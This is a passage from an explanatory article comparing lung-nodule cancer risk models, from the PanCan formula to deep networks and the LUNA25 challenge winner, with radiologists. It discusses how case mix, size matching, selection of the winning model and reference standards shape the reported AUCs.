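If van Riel and colleagues had pooled all their benign nodules, which were almost evenly split, the result would have been about 0.82 for the model and 0.86 for the readers. A headline would then have reported a clear win for the doctors. With the random nodules alone, it would have reported a draw. (The figures for mixtures are approximate because the study calculated its AUCs from smooth curves fitted to the scores, not by counting pairs.)

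The 84 per cent figure is uncertain because the model's lead on random nodules was not statistically significant. If its true lead there were 0.01, the model would need 92 per cent random nodules to outperform the readers, and if it had no true lead, it would not outperform them on any mixture. The evidence for the readers' lead on size-matched nodules is much stronger.

AUC does not depend on the number of cancers. Having twice as many cancers of the same kind would leave every AUC in the table unchanged, but it would increase the share of nodules above a given threshold that are cancers.

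### Chicago readers and the effect of seeing the score

Heber MacMahon and colleagues at the University of Chicago found a similar result with American scans in a 2019 study in *Chest*. They took 100 NLST cases with nodules of 4 to 20 mm, of which 20 were cancers and 80 were benign nodules of similar size. Three experienced chest radiologists and three trainees estimated each nodule's cancer risk before and after seeing the PanCan model's result (M3 India, *Accuracy of the Vancouver Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Model*, 2019).

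MacMahon had presented the work at a conference in 2016. AuntMinnie's *Vancouver lung cancer predictor works in NLST* reports AUCs from that talk of 0.80 for the model, 0.85 for the readers alone and 0.84 for the readers with the model's score. MacMahon said that even the trainees, who had less than eight weeks' experience, seemed to have some advantage over the model.

The readers' lead in the Chicago study was about half as large as in the Danish study, and it depends on only 20 cancers. Each cancer accounts for a twentieth of the AUC, so a single one that every reader ranked at the top and the formula ranked at the bottom would produce the whole difference of 0.05. The Chicago study is therefore useful mainly because it agrees with the larger Danish one despite using different readers and a different trial.

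It also tested whether readers improve when they see the model's score, which van Riel and colleagues did not test. They did not improve, which is unsurprising for nodules like these. The formula could give them little information beyond the effect of size, and they could already see the nodule's edges and surroundings, which the formula mostly leaves out. The result is little evidence about whether a score would help readers with ordinary screening nodules, or whether a score from a deep network that uses more of the image would help.

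Size matching makes nodule size, the formula's best predictor, less useful, and MacMahon gave another reason why it favours radiologists. Most cancers in the NLST are larger than the benign nodules, so benign nodules chosen to match them are larger than average. Larger nodules have more distinctive shapes and edges, which makes them easier to judge by eye. A radiologist can see whether a 12 mm nodule has strands running into the lung, but a 4 mm nodule may show hardly any detail.

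### One formula, many AUCs

The PanCan model has not changed since 2013, so differences among its AUCs must come from the nodules, the inputs or the way investigators count. In the same conference session as MacMahon, Charles White of the University of Maryland presented the model's results on first-round NLST scans with nodules of all sizes. White, Dharaiya and colleagues later published the work as *The Vancouver Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Model*. There were 116 cancers among 4,431 nodules, and AuntMinnie reports an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.80 on MacMahon's cases from the same trial. The 0.963 may be somewhat inflated, since White could use only 39 per cent of the participants' scans, partly because the trial's records often did not show which of a patient's nodules was the cancer.

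Results also differ among sets that include nodules of all sizes. In an earlier test on the Danish trial, the model's AUC was 0.834, about 0.1 lower than in the comparison with random nodules. Van Riel and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the rules for recording nodules. A trial that records every tiny spot has many benign nodules that are easy to rank below a cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the Canadian study behind the model included nodules from 1 or 2 mm upwards, while the NLST counted only those of at least 4 mm.

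Size-matched sets also differ in difficulty. PanCan's AUC was 0.80 in Chicago and 0.706 in the Danish study. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* used a slightly smaller Danish size-matched set of 59 cancers and 116 benign nodules, on which PanCan's AUC was 0.75, according to AuntMinnie. Even when investigators match nodules by size, the result depends on how close the match is and which cancers they started with.

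The later test on three European trials is especially helpful because it applied the same formula to three case mixes. *Lung Cancer Screening* gives these results:

| Nodules | Cancers | Benign | PanCan AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 180 | 7,614 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 15 mm only | 129 | 2,086 | 0.86 |
| Size-matched | 180 | 360 | 0.60 |

Restricting the set to nodules of 5 to 15 mm removed 73 per cent of the benign nodules but only 28 per cent of the cancers. Most of the benign nodules removed were presumably very small and so easy to rank. A deep network's accuracy also fell on the harder sets (0.94, 0.90 and 0.79), but much less than the formula's did.

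### Nodules found in other ways

The case mix changes even more outside screening. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison, tested eight models on groups of patients from several American hospitals and the NLST. Some patients had nodules from screening. Others had incidental nodules, which doctors notice on a scan done for another reason, and a third kind had nodules suspicious enough for a biopsy through the airways. The AUCs here compare patients, not individual nodules. These are the results for the PanCan formula and for Sybil, the network that scores a whole scan:

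| Patients | Number | With cancer | PanCan | Sybil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST screening, with a nodule | 896 | 16% | 0.789 | 0.879 |
| Vanderbilt screening | 882 | 3% | not tested | 0.779 |
| Incidental, Pittsburgh | 117 | 41% | 0.885 | 0.889 |
| Incidental, Vanderbilt | 364 | 65% | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Incidental, Denver | 115 | 50% | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Incidental, 12 centres, size-matched | 131 | 49% | 0.662 | 0.606 |
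| Biopsied, Vanderbilt | 373 | 62% | 0.497 | 0.623 |

No model performed best in every group of patients. The formula's AUC ranged from 0.885 in Pittsburgh to 0.497 for the biopsied nodules. That range is far wider than any gap between the model and the readers in the Danish or Chicago studies. Both models did poorly on the group from 12 centres, in which the organisers had matched patients with and without cancer by nodule size. The best AUC in that group, 0.823, came from a model that compares successive scans.

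Every model that Li and colleagues could test on the biopsied nodules performed poorly, with AUCs from 0.497 to 0.623. Selection probably explains much of this, because doctors order a biopsy when a nodule is large, spiky or otherwise worrying, so biopsied benign nodules tend to have the same warning signs as cancers. The patients also differed from those the formula was designed for. About a quarter had never smoked, and half had a history of cancer, which the formula does not include.

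The formula's AUC of 0.497 may also reflect a unit error. The paper lists the average size of these nodules as 2.2 mm, which is far too small for a biopsy and must mean 2.2 cm. If the investigators entered sizes into the formula in the wrong unit, its result would be unreliable. Such an error cannot explain the general failure, however, because Sybil's AUC was also low and Sybil does not use an entered size.

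AUCs also varied within the screening setting. Sybil's fell from 0.881 on the full NLST test group to 0.779 on Vanderbilt's screening patients. Li and colleagues note that models tend to work best at the kind of site where they were trained, and Sybil was trained on NLST scans. The formula was not trained on NLST scans, yet its AUC of 0.789 on NLST patients is far below White's 0.963. White compared nodules from first-round scans, while Li and colleagues compared patients, included scans from later rounds and had a much higher share of people with cancer. It is hard to say which difference mattered most.

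The kinds of cancer in a test set also affect the result. Small-cell lung cancer grows quickly and is often advanced when doctors first see it, so it seldom appears as a typical small nodule. Among the NLST patients with nodules, Sybil had an AUC of 0.728 for small-cell cancers, of which there were only 18, and 0.899 for other lung cancers. For Vanderbilt's incidental nodules, the PanCan formula did better on small-cell cancers (0.794) than on the rest (0.688). A test set with a different mix of cancer types could therefore favour a different model, even if the benign nodules were the same.

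Li and colleagues did not have radiologists score these patients, so their study does not show whether radiologists would have done better or worse than the models. Radiologists would probably have found the biopsied nodules difficult too, because other doctors had already ruled out the obviously harmless ones.

### Which mix is fair?

Sets that include nodules of all sizes have the advantage of resembling screening, where a programme has to sort every nodule it finds. Size is legitimate evidence of cancer risk, and a formula that gets most of its accuracy from diameter is still accurate. On the random Danish nodules, one such formula did about as well as experienced radiologists.

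But much of that accuracy comes from ranking easy pairs correctly. *Enhancing Cancer Prediction in Challenging Screen-Detected Incident Lung Nodules* (2022) argues that tests may exaggerate a model's performance by including nodules too small to lead to any meaningful intervention. About half of the random benign nodules in the Danish study were no larger than 5 mm. If such a nodule is solid and appears on a first scan, Lung-RADS calls only for the next routine scan. Ranking it below a 15 mm cancer improves the AUC without changing anyone's care. Easy pairs also make good and mediocre scorers look alike, because both rank nearly all of them correctly.

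Size-matched sets avoid this problem and test whether a scorer can do more than measure size. This is closer to a radiologist's task with a 12 mm nodule, which is already too large to simply wait a year. However, matching excludes most of the benign nodules. In *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, a study of incidental nodules, close matching left only 47 of 359 benign nodules and raised their median size from 6.4 to 11.2 mm, almost the same as that of the cancers. The matched set also had no part-solid nodules, although the complete set had 19. A result on those 47 benign nodules may not apply to the other 312.

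Matching also favours whichever side relies less on the matched feature. Investigators could instead choose benign nodules with the same borders and distortion of the surrounding lung as the cancers, and let the sizes differ. The radiologists would then lose much of their advantage while the model kept its best predictor, and the model might well outperform them. That result would not show that radiologists judge nodules badly. Similarly, 0.706 is the PanCan model's accuracy when investigators have deliberately made nodule size, its main source of information, less useful, and should not be read as its true accuracy with the easy cases removed.

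For decisions about follow-up, the most relevant test is probably one limited to the sizes at which doctors are unsure what to do, with benign nodules and cancers of each size in their natural proportions. Scorers can then still use size as evidence, but they get no credit for dismissing the tiniest nodules. The European set of 5 to 15 mm nodules comes close to this. The formula's AUC was 0.86 on that set, compared with 0.93 for all sizes and 0.60 for the size-matched set. That test compared the formula only with a deep network, so it does not show how radiologists would have done on the same nodules.

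## Deep networks compared with radiologists on single scans

In 2017, readers beat the PanCan formula by 0.11 on size-matched nodules, probably because they could use the nodules' edges and surroundings. Deep networks can use these features too, and several studies have since compared them with radiologists on single scans, with no earlier scan to show growth. In 2021, a network scored 0.04 higher than radiologists on nearly the same nodules as in 2017, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In 2026, LUNA25's winning model scored 0.08 higher than radiologists on a different set of nodules, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

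### Three algorithms from the 2017 competition

The organisers of the 2017 Data Science Bowl never tested the winning algorithms on independent scans, according to Health Imaging. Jacobs, Setio and colleagues (2021) did so in *Deep learning for lung cancer detection on screening CT scans*, and also compared the algorithms with 11 radiologists. They used 300 scans, half from the competition's data and half from another source. Each half had 50 scans with cancer and 100 without. The algorithms, named after their teams, and the radiologists each gave every scan a single score.

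| | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Difference from radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, average | 0.917 | 0.889 to 0.945 | |
| JWDH | 0.902 | 0.871 to 0.932 | p = 0.29 |
| Aidence | 0.900 | 0.870 to 0.928 | p = 0.26 |
| grt123 | 0.877 | 0.842 to 0.910 | p = 0.02 |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. (Health Imaging gave Aidence's AUC as 0.92, which is too high.)

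The radiologists had the highest AUC, but only one algorithm, Liao and colleagues' grt123, did significantly worse than they did. It had won the competition but came last of the three algorithms in the new test. The differences among the three were small enough that chance could have changed their order, so winning one test is weak evidence that an algorithm is better than its closest rivals.

These results provide little evidence about performance on difficult nodules. The algorithms had to find anything suspicious as well as judge it, and a scan-level AUC measures how well they distinguish people with cancer from people without it, rather than malignant nodules from benign ones.

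### The Danish nodules again

Venkadesh and colleagues ran a comparison much closer to the 2017 one. In *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, they tested the Radboud network on 59 cancers from the Danish trial, first against random benign nodules and then against size-matched ones. These are the AUCs for the network and four thoracic radiologists, with confidence intervals in brackets:

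| Benign nodules | Network | Thoracic radiologists | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 random | 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.81 to 0.98) | 0.11 |
| 116 size-matched | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.91) | 0.82 (0.74 to 0.89) | 0.26 |

Matching nodules for size lowered the network's AUC by 0.10 and the radiologists' by 0.08. In 2017, size matching had lowered the PanCan formula's AUC by 0.23. The network was evidently using features that remain informative when size is not. Venkadesh and colleagues drew the same conclusion because, of these two sets, the network significantly outperformed the formula only on the one with size-matched nodules.

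Size-matched benign nodules were still hard for the network to tell from cancers. Grand Challenge lists the network's sensitivity at the threshold where 90 per cent of benign nodules test negative. With random benign nodules, the network found 54 of the 59 cancers. With size-matched ones, it found 32, or 54 per cent (confidence interval 32 to 78 per cent), and would have wrongly flagged about a dozen benign nodules.

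RSNA's *AI Predicts Lung Cancer Risk* (2021) describes several nodules on which the network and the 11 clinicians in the study agreed or disagreed:

| Nodule | Network | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mm part-solid cancer | suspicious | seven of 11 did not suspect cancer |
| 11 mm cancer | benign | most were moderately suspicious |
| 16 mm benign lesion | highly suspicious | benign |
| 8 mm benign nodule | benign | moderately suspicious |
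| 5 mm cancer | benign | benign |
| 29 mm benign lesion (pneumonia) | suspicious | suspicious |

Methods with similar AUCs can make different mistakes. In an editorial on the study, Martin Tammemägi, one of the PanCan model's developers, was concerned that some of the network's wrong scores were close to 0 or 1. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI Takes LDCT Further for Lung Cancer Prediction* (2021), he warned that a doctor who trusted such a score could harm a patient.

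The clinicians' scores were very probably the ones that van Riel and colleagues had collected for their 2017 study. Both panels consisted of four radiologists, five radiologists in training and two lung specialists. Both studies used nodules from the Danish trial, and the numbers nearly match, with three fewer cancers in 2021 and two fewer benign nodules in each group. Setio also writes in *Pulmonary nodules malignancy prediction in CT images* that the 2021 study expanded a project from his doctoral thesis, which had already compared a network with expert readers. This evidence isn't proof, and the radiologists' AUCs differ slightly between the two studies (0.919 and 0.844 in 2017, 0.90 and 0.82 in 2021), though dropping a few nodules or calculating the AUC differently could account for that.

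If the scores are the same, the two studies amount to one test of radiologists. The later work by Obreja and colleagues may be part of the same test, since according to RSNA it also used Danish scans and 11 clinicians. Reusing the scores also has an advantage, because with the same readers and almost the same nodules, the better result in 2021 must come mainly from replacing the formula with a network.

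### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

The network's lead over the radiologists in the 2021 study was not statistically significant, so Diagnostic Imaging overstated the result when it reported that the network had "far outperformed" the clinicians as well as the PanCan model. The data also do not establish that the network and the radiologists were equally good, although readers can easily take that from the study's own summary, which called the network "comparable to thoracic radiologists".

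With a p-value of 0.26, the gap of 0.04 on the size-matched nodules is compatible with no real difference, but also with many other differences. Anyone can work out roughly which ones from the published numbers:

1. A p-value of 0.26 corresponds to a difference 1.13 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error.
2. The difference is 0.04, so the standard error is about 0.04 / 1.13 = 0.035.
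3. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 0.07.

The true difference could therefore be from 0.03 in the radiologists' favour to 0.11 in the network's. A lead of 0.11 would match the readers' lead over the PanCan formula in 2017, which nobody described as comparable performance. The same calculation for the random nodules gives a range from 0.01 in the radiologists' favour to 0.13 in the network's.

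The range is wide because the study was small, with only 59 cancers and four radiologists. On the random nodules, the radiologists' confidence interval was almost three times as wide as the network's, partly because four radiologists are too few to represent the profession and could by chance have been unusually good or bad.

To show that two scorers are equivalent, investigators have to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.05, the interval would have to lie between −0.05 and +0.05. The 2021 interval for size-matched nodules, −0.03 to +0.11, extends past the upper limit. Non-inferiority is the weaker claim that the new method is not worse by more than the margin. It depends only on the lower end of the interval, and −0.03 is within the limit. If Venkadesh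 and colleagues had set this margin beforehand, they could have concluded that the network was at most slightly worse than the radiologists and possibly much better.

The Jacobs study's results instead slightly favor the radiologists. For JWDH, the best of its three algorithms, the range is from about 0.04 worse than the radiologists to 0.01 better. Both studies' results were described as "no significant difference", but JWDH was probably a little worse than radiologists and the other algorithm was probably somewhat better.

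### How LUNA25 worked

LUNA25 was designed to give a more precise answer by including more cancers and many more readers. Its protocol, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, set out the hypothesis in March 2025 that the best models would be non-inferior to the average radiologist. The organisers did not set out to show that the models were better.

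Teams trained their models on 6,163 nodules from 4,069 first-round NLST scans, which the organisers had made public. During the development phase, they could enter a model up to 15 times, according to LUNA25's *Rules*, and compare results on a leaderboard. The final test in July 2025 used 156 cancers and 312 size-matched benign nodules that no team had seen. All were between 5 and 15 mm and came from the Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian trials. The organisers ranked the models by AUC alone.

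Two precautions prevented teams from adjusting their models to the test nodules. The organisers allowed each team one entry in the closed testing phase and hid all results until it had ended, according to *Submissions to the Closed Testing Phase* (drepeeters, 2025), a notice on the competition's forum. They also ran the models on their own computers without internet access, so nobody could copy the scans or send in scores from elsewhere.

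From June to September 2025, radiologists scored 300 of the same nodules, 100 cancerous and 200 benign, which the organisers had picked at random from the test set.

Radboudumc did not describe the winning model's design, and it is unclear what data its developer, the German start-up, used. Teams competing for prizes could add other data to the NLST scans if they published that data, and companies that only wanted to benchmark a product could use private data without publishing anything. The model's lead over the radiologists could therefore come from a better design, more training scans or both.

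More is known about an entry by Park and Jung, of the South Korean company VUNO, who trained their network in three stages. It first learned to predict nine properties of nodules, such as spiculation and calcification, from radiologists' ratings in an older public collection. It then learned to separate malignant from benign nodules, first in that collection and the LUNA25 data together, then in the LUNA25 data alone. They repeated this with seven different divisions of the data and averaged the resulting models.

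Their combined model reached an AUC of 0.937 on the development leaderboard, far above the 0.78 with which the German model later beat the radiologists. But the leaderboard came from a different phase of the competition, and its nodules were probably much easier. A company that quoted only its leaderboard result would give a misleading impression of how well its model performs on difficult ones.

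### The result

Peeters and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.78 for the winning model on the 300 nodules (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.84) and an average of 0.70 for the 65 radiologists (0.65 to 0.74), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). The model's true lead is between about 0.03 and 0.13, by the method used above for the 2021 study. This result is stronger than the non-inferiority the organisers had expected.

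They also compared decisions. A nodule counted as positive if the radiologist had called it intermediate or high risk. The model has no such categories of its own, so the investigators had to choose a threshold for it, and they did this in two ways:

- At matched specificity, the model raises as many false alarms as the radiologists, and the comparison is between the numbers of cancers found. The model found 12 per cent more.
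- At matched sensitivity, the model finds as many cancers as the radiologists, and the comparison is between the numbers of false alarms. The model raised 20 per cent fewer.

In an invented example, the average radiologist calls 70 of the 100 cancers and 80 of the 200 benign nodules positive. At the first threshold, the model also flags 80 benign nodules but finds about 78 cancers, or 82 if the 12 per cent means percentage points. At the second, it also finds 70 cancers but flags only 64 benign nodules, taking the 20 per cent as a share of the radiologists' false alarms. A hospital would have to choose one threshold, so it could have either benefit in full or, with a threshold in between, some of both. Radboudumc's announcement is confusing on this point because it gives 12 per cent more cancers and 20 per cent fewer false alarms together, as results at a single "clinically relevant threshold".

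These percentages also apply only to this kind of test set, which has far more cancers and far fewer tiny benign nodules than screening produces. *Designing UNICORN* (2026) presents a set of tests for medical AI, one of which has a more natural mix. It uses 533 Danish nodules of all sizes, each from a different person, with no added cancers. No one has yet compared radiologists with LUNA25's winner on a set like that.

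### A winner picked on the test nodules

The organisers chose the winner by its AUC on the 468 test nodules, and the 300 nodules for the comparison with radiologists came from those same 468. This gives the winner an advantage. A model's AUC depends partly on how well the particular set of nodules happens to suit it, so the model with the highest AUC is likely to be good but also likely to have been lucky. Its AUC would tend to be lower on new nodules.

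The size of this effect depends on how many teams took part and how close they were. Suppose that 20 teams entered equally good models, each with a true AUC of 0.76. The confidence interval for the winner implies a standard error of about 0.028 on 300 nodules, and hence about 0.022 on 468. Much of this error is shared, since a difficult set of nodules lowers every model's AUC. If the part that differs from model to model has a standard deviation of 0.012, the luckiest of 20 models will on average score 1.87 standard deviations too high:

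0.76 + 1.87 × 0.012 = 0.78

In this example, the winner would have an AUC of 0.78 despite being no better than the other 19 models, and its true lead over the average radiologist would be 0.06 instead of 0.08. With only five equally good teams, luck would add about 0.014 to the winner's AUC. If the winner was better than its rivals, luck would add even less.

Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. Even after subtracting 0.02, the lead would remain statistically significant, though less clearly so. But the p-value of 0.001 is valid only if the investigators picked the model before seeing its results, and Peeters and colleagues report neither a correction for selection nor the other entrants' AUCs in their abstract. If the second to fifth models scored 0.77, readers could be fairly confident that good networks in general beat the average radiologist on these nodules. If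 they scored 0.72, the result would depend on one model that may have done well by chance.

The organisers could check this without new scans. The radiologists did not score 168 of the test nodules, 56 of them cancers. The organisers could remove the advantage by ranking the models on those nodules and then comparing the top one with the radiologists on the other 300. With so few cancers, the ranking might not identify the best model reliably, but the comparison with radiologists would be fair whichever model came first.

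### Best model, average radiologist

LUNA25 compared the best of many models with the average of 65 radiologists, which favoured the model. According to Radboudumc, the model outscored 62 of the radiologists individually, so three did at least as well. The best radiologist would almost certainly have beaten the average model, but that comparison would have been unfair too. The top model and the top radiologist will both have been partly lucky, because each was picked as the best of many.

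Comparing the best model with the average radiologist is still useful, because a hospital can buy one model and use it for every patient, but it cannot have the best of 65 radiologists read every scan. The average radiologist's performance is closer to what a patient can expect. However, LUNA25 does not show that the model would do better than an unusually skilled chest radiologist.

The average AUC of the 65 radiologists measures how well they did individually. Averaging their scores for each nodule would cancel out many individual errors, and the combined score would probably have a higher AUC than most of them have alone. Many models, including the Radboud network and Park and Jung's, get some of their accuracy from this kind of averaging. Screening programmes can't ask dozens of doctors about each nodule, but the likely benefit of averaging suggests that some of the gap between the radiologists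 and the model comes from individual radiologists' inconsistency, rather than from information in the scan that only a computer can use.

The LUNA25 website states that 75 readers completed all 300 cases, but Peeters and colleagues analysed 65, and neither the website nor the study's abstract explains the difference. The organisers may have excluded people who were not fully qualified radiologists, or whose scores were incomplete or unusable. They do not seem to have excluded particular countries, since the 71 finishers named on the website work in 23 countries and Radboudumc also gives 23 countries for the 65.

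The ten excluded readers could hardly have changed the main result. Including them would raise the average AUC from 0.70 to 0.713 if they averaged 0.80, well above the rest, or lower it to 0.687 if they averaged 0.60. Their exclusion could matter more for the claim about 62 of 65, since a few excellent readers among the ten would change that count noticeably.

### Did radiologists get worse?

On the size-matched Danish nodules, thoracic radiologists had an AUC of 0.82 and the 2021 network had 0.86. In LUNA25, the radiologists had 0.70 and the winning model had 0.78. Since the model AUC was also lower in LUNA25, the radiologists' lower AUC does not show that radiologists had become worse at judging nodules.

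Nodule size is the most likely explanation. The Danish set included lesions of up to 29 mm, and even after matching, its cancers were somewhat larger than its benign nodules. In LUNA25 every nodule was between 5 and 15 mm, which limited differences in size and excluded the large cancers that are often easiest to recognise.

Models that stay the same from one test to the next can show how much harder the newer nodules were. Like LUNA25, *External test of a deep learning algorithm* used size-matched nodules from the three European trials, though not only nodules of 5 to 15 mm. These are the AUCs on the Danish size-matched nodules and on the European ones:

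| | Danish nodules | European nodules | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanCan formula | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Radboud network | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Radiologists (European figure from LUNA25) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

The radiologists' fall is between those of the two models, so harder nodules could account for all of it.

The readers also differed. The 0.82 comes from four specialists in chest imaging, while LUNA25 recruited radiologists with varying levels of expertise. In the 2017 study, the trainees and lung specialists had an average AUC 0.04 lower than the four radiologists on size-matched nodules, so expertise could explain some of the drop. The radiologists in the 2017 study and in LUNA25 also received different information about the patients and worked under different conditions.

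It is just as hard to tell whether the models improved between 2021 and 2026. The Radboud network's AUC of 0.79 on the European nodules is about the same as the winner's 0.78 in LUNA25, although the two sets were not identical. The leads over radiologists are also compatible with each other:

| | Model's lead | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Venkadesh and colleagues, size-matched | +0.04 | −0.03 to +0.11 |
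| LUNA25, size-matched, 5 to 15 mm | +0.08 | +0.03 to +0.13 |

A true lead of 0.06 for the networks would fit both studies well, and it is also what would remain of the LUNA25 result after subtracting 0.02 for selection. The change from "comparable" in 2021 to "superior" in 2026 may therefore be due more to the larger study than to better software. LUNA25 had 100 cancers and 65 radiologists, compared with 59 cancers and four radiologists in the earlier study, so it could detect a difference that the earlier study would probably have missed. The clear improvement came before that change, when networks that analyse the image replaced a formula that relied mostly on size.

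### A larger lead on American scans

*Rethinking Lung Cancer Screening* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) reported an AUC of 0.975 for a model on scans of 481 NLST participants, compared with 0.89 for radiologists. Twenty radiologists took part, with four reading each scan. The model did better than each of the 12 radiologists who had read enough scans with cancer to be compared individually. Thirteen of the 15 authors work for Median Technologies, which develops the model.

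The model's lead is similar to the one in LUNA25, but here the radiologists had to find the nodules themselves. They overlooked 8.2 per cent of the malignant ones, which were 7.3 mm across on average. The model found all of these, so some of its advantage came from detection, which LUNA25 did not test.

The scans were also easier to classify. On an overlapping and larger group of NLST participants, the PanCan formula had an AUC of 0.939, using nodules that the trial's radiologists had found. For people with cancer, Bodard and colleagues used the last scan in the year before diagnosis, when the tumour was likely to be largest. For people without cancer, they used the earliest scan available. The groups may therefore differ in scan timing as well as disease, and a network could learn to use this difference if it affects the image.

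The model outperformed radiologists by much more on the smallest nodules, from 4 mm to just under 10 mm (0.960 against 0.773). Radiologists would benefit most from help with nodules like these, but the comparison included only 11 people with cancer, so the figures are very uncertain.

Bodard and colleagues had trained their model on other scans from the NLST, and the similar scanners and patients probably helped it. They also tested it on 273 people from outside the trial, 91 of them with cancer, and its AUC fell to 0.945. It was 0.969 on the American scans in this group and 0.874 on the European ones. Bodard and colleagues think the European figure was likely lower because those participants all had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition usually caused by smoking. Radiologists did not score these scans, and they too might have found damaged lungs harder to read.

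## What counts as cancer: the reference standard

An AUC compares scores with labels, so wrong labels make it misleading. In every comparison so far, investigators had already labeled each nodule as cancerous or benign, and the procedure they used is the reference standard. A scan alone seldom shows whether a nodule is cancerous, and doctors can't justify taking tissue from thousands of harmless 5 mm nodules, so most studies combine several kinds of evidence.

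Wrong labels can lower both sides' scores without changing which side is ahead. Suppose that 10 per cent of the nodules labelled as cancer were really ordinary benign nodules. One in ten of the comparisons behind the AUC would then be between two benign nodules, with a 50 per cent chance of being scored as correct. A true AUC of 0.78 would fall to 0.752 (0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.5) and a true AUC of 0.70 to 0.68, so the lead would shrink from 0.08 to 0.072. Errors do more damage when they are related to one side's judgement, for example because radiologists' suspicions helped to decide the labels.

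### How investigators decide

Investigators rely on four kinds of evidence:

- **Tissue.** A pathologist examines a sample from a biopsy or an operation. This is the strongest evidence of cancer. A benign result is a little weaker, because a needle can miss a small tumour.
- **Repeat scans.** A nodule that disappears, or stays the same size for about two years, is probably benign, since most cancers grow noticeably in that time.
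- **No later diagnosis.** Investigators search medical records or a cancer registry, a database of all the cancers diagnosed in a region. If the person does not appear there, their nodules count as benign. This requires no further scans, but it misses people who moved away and cancers that nobody diagnosed.
- **Opinion.** Radiologists look at the scan and judge whether the nodule is malignant.

*Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy*, a study of incidental nodules, uses typical rules for classifying them. A nodule counted as malignant only if a pathologist had confirmed the cancer. It counted as benign if it had stayed stable or shrunk over at least two years, had vanished, had benign tissue, or had the typical shape and position of a small lymph node. All other nodules counted as indeterminate. This standard is fairly strict, but it still relies on some judgment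 because a radiologist has to recognise the lymph nodes.

Two other studies used quite different rules for what counted as cancer. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software helped American and Japanese radiologists read screening scans. *Added Value of Computer-aided CT Image Features for Early Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with three radiologists on nodules that had all led to a biopsy.

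| Study | Cancer | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| van Riel and colleagues | tissue diagnosis at any time in follow-up | no cancer in about ten years |
| *Designing UNICORN* | tissue diagnosis | person without lung cancer, at least two years of repeat scans |
| Kiraly and colleagues | tissue diagnosis within two years of the scan | no cancer diagnosis for at least two years |
| Huang and colleagues | cancer found at biopsy | no cancer found at biopsy |

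Of the eleven studies that Geppert and colleagues reviewed, five measured accuracy for cancer. Two of these relied on medical records, one used tissue and long-term follow-up, and two did not report their reference standard.

### Agreement with radiologists

Much research on nodules has used radiologists' opinion alone as the reference standard, because a large public collection of rated scans, LIDC-IDRI (LIDC), has been available for years. It contains 1,018 CT cases from 1,010 patients, according to TCIA, the archive that hosts it. Four experienced radiologists marked the nodules in each case, first alone and then after seeing the others' anonymous marks, and they did not have to agree. They also rated how likely each larger nodule was to be cancer, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious). *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction* (Zhang, Gu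 and colleagues, 2022) reports that the radiologists had no clinical information, so they assumed every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. Of 53 papers on classifying nodules with deep learning that Zhang and colleagues assessed, 40 used LIDC.

Actual diagnoses exist for only 157 of the patients, and *3D multi-view convolutional neural networks for lung nodule classification* could extract usable information for 96 of them. Some diagnoses apply to the patient rather than to a particular nodule. TCIA states that the project is over and no more diagnoses will follow.

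Researchers therefore turn the ratings into labels, usually by averaging them or taking the median, and leave out nodules with a middling result. *3D-Morphomics, Morphological Features on CT scans for lung nodule malignancy diagnosis* (2022) dropped nodules with a median rating of 3, leaving 352 "malignant" and 304 "benign" ones. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* used only nodules rated 1, 4 or 5. This removes the nodules that experts were unsure about, which are also the ones a doctor would most want help with.

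The larger problem is that no model can beat radiologists on labels that radiologists made. Suppose a panel judges 100 nodules and is right about 85. A perfect model would match only 85 of the panel's labels, while a model that copied the panel, including its mistakes, would match all 100. A fifth radiologist who agreed with the panel on 90 nodules would also appear to be better than the perfect model. A high score on LIDC labels is good evidence that a model can reproduce radiologists' judgement, but no evidence that it recognises cancer better than they do.

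Opinion labels are also easier to learn than tissue labels. *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (2022) reports that a network trained and tested on opinion labels did much better than one trained and tested on tissue labels, with similar numbers of training nodules. This is to be expected, because the radiologists rated what they could see in the image, whereas a pathologist's diagnosis may depend on differences too fine for a CT scan to show.

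Zhang and colleagues tested how well a network trained on LIDC ratings recognises real cancers. They used 180 solid nodules from a Shanghai hospital, half of them malignant, all with a tissue diagnosis. The network classified 88 of the 90 cancers correctly, but only 21 of the 90 benign nodules. A network trained on the Shanghai nodules had about the same overall accuracy (62 per cent, compared with 61), but its errors were more evenly divided between the two groups. It classified 57 cancers and 54 benign nodules correctly.

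Zhang and colleagues suspected that the LIDC radiologists had leaned towards calling nodules malignant. They may be right, but their test exaggerates this bias. Doctors had taken tissue from all 180 nodules in the test, presumably because most looked worrying. A network that imitates radiologists would call such nodules malignant even if the radiologists' ratings were sound for ordinary ones. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled the LIDC nodules according to which Shanghai nodules they most resembled, more than half of those originally scored 4 were labelled benign. Training on the new labels raised accuracy to a still modest 67 per cent.

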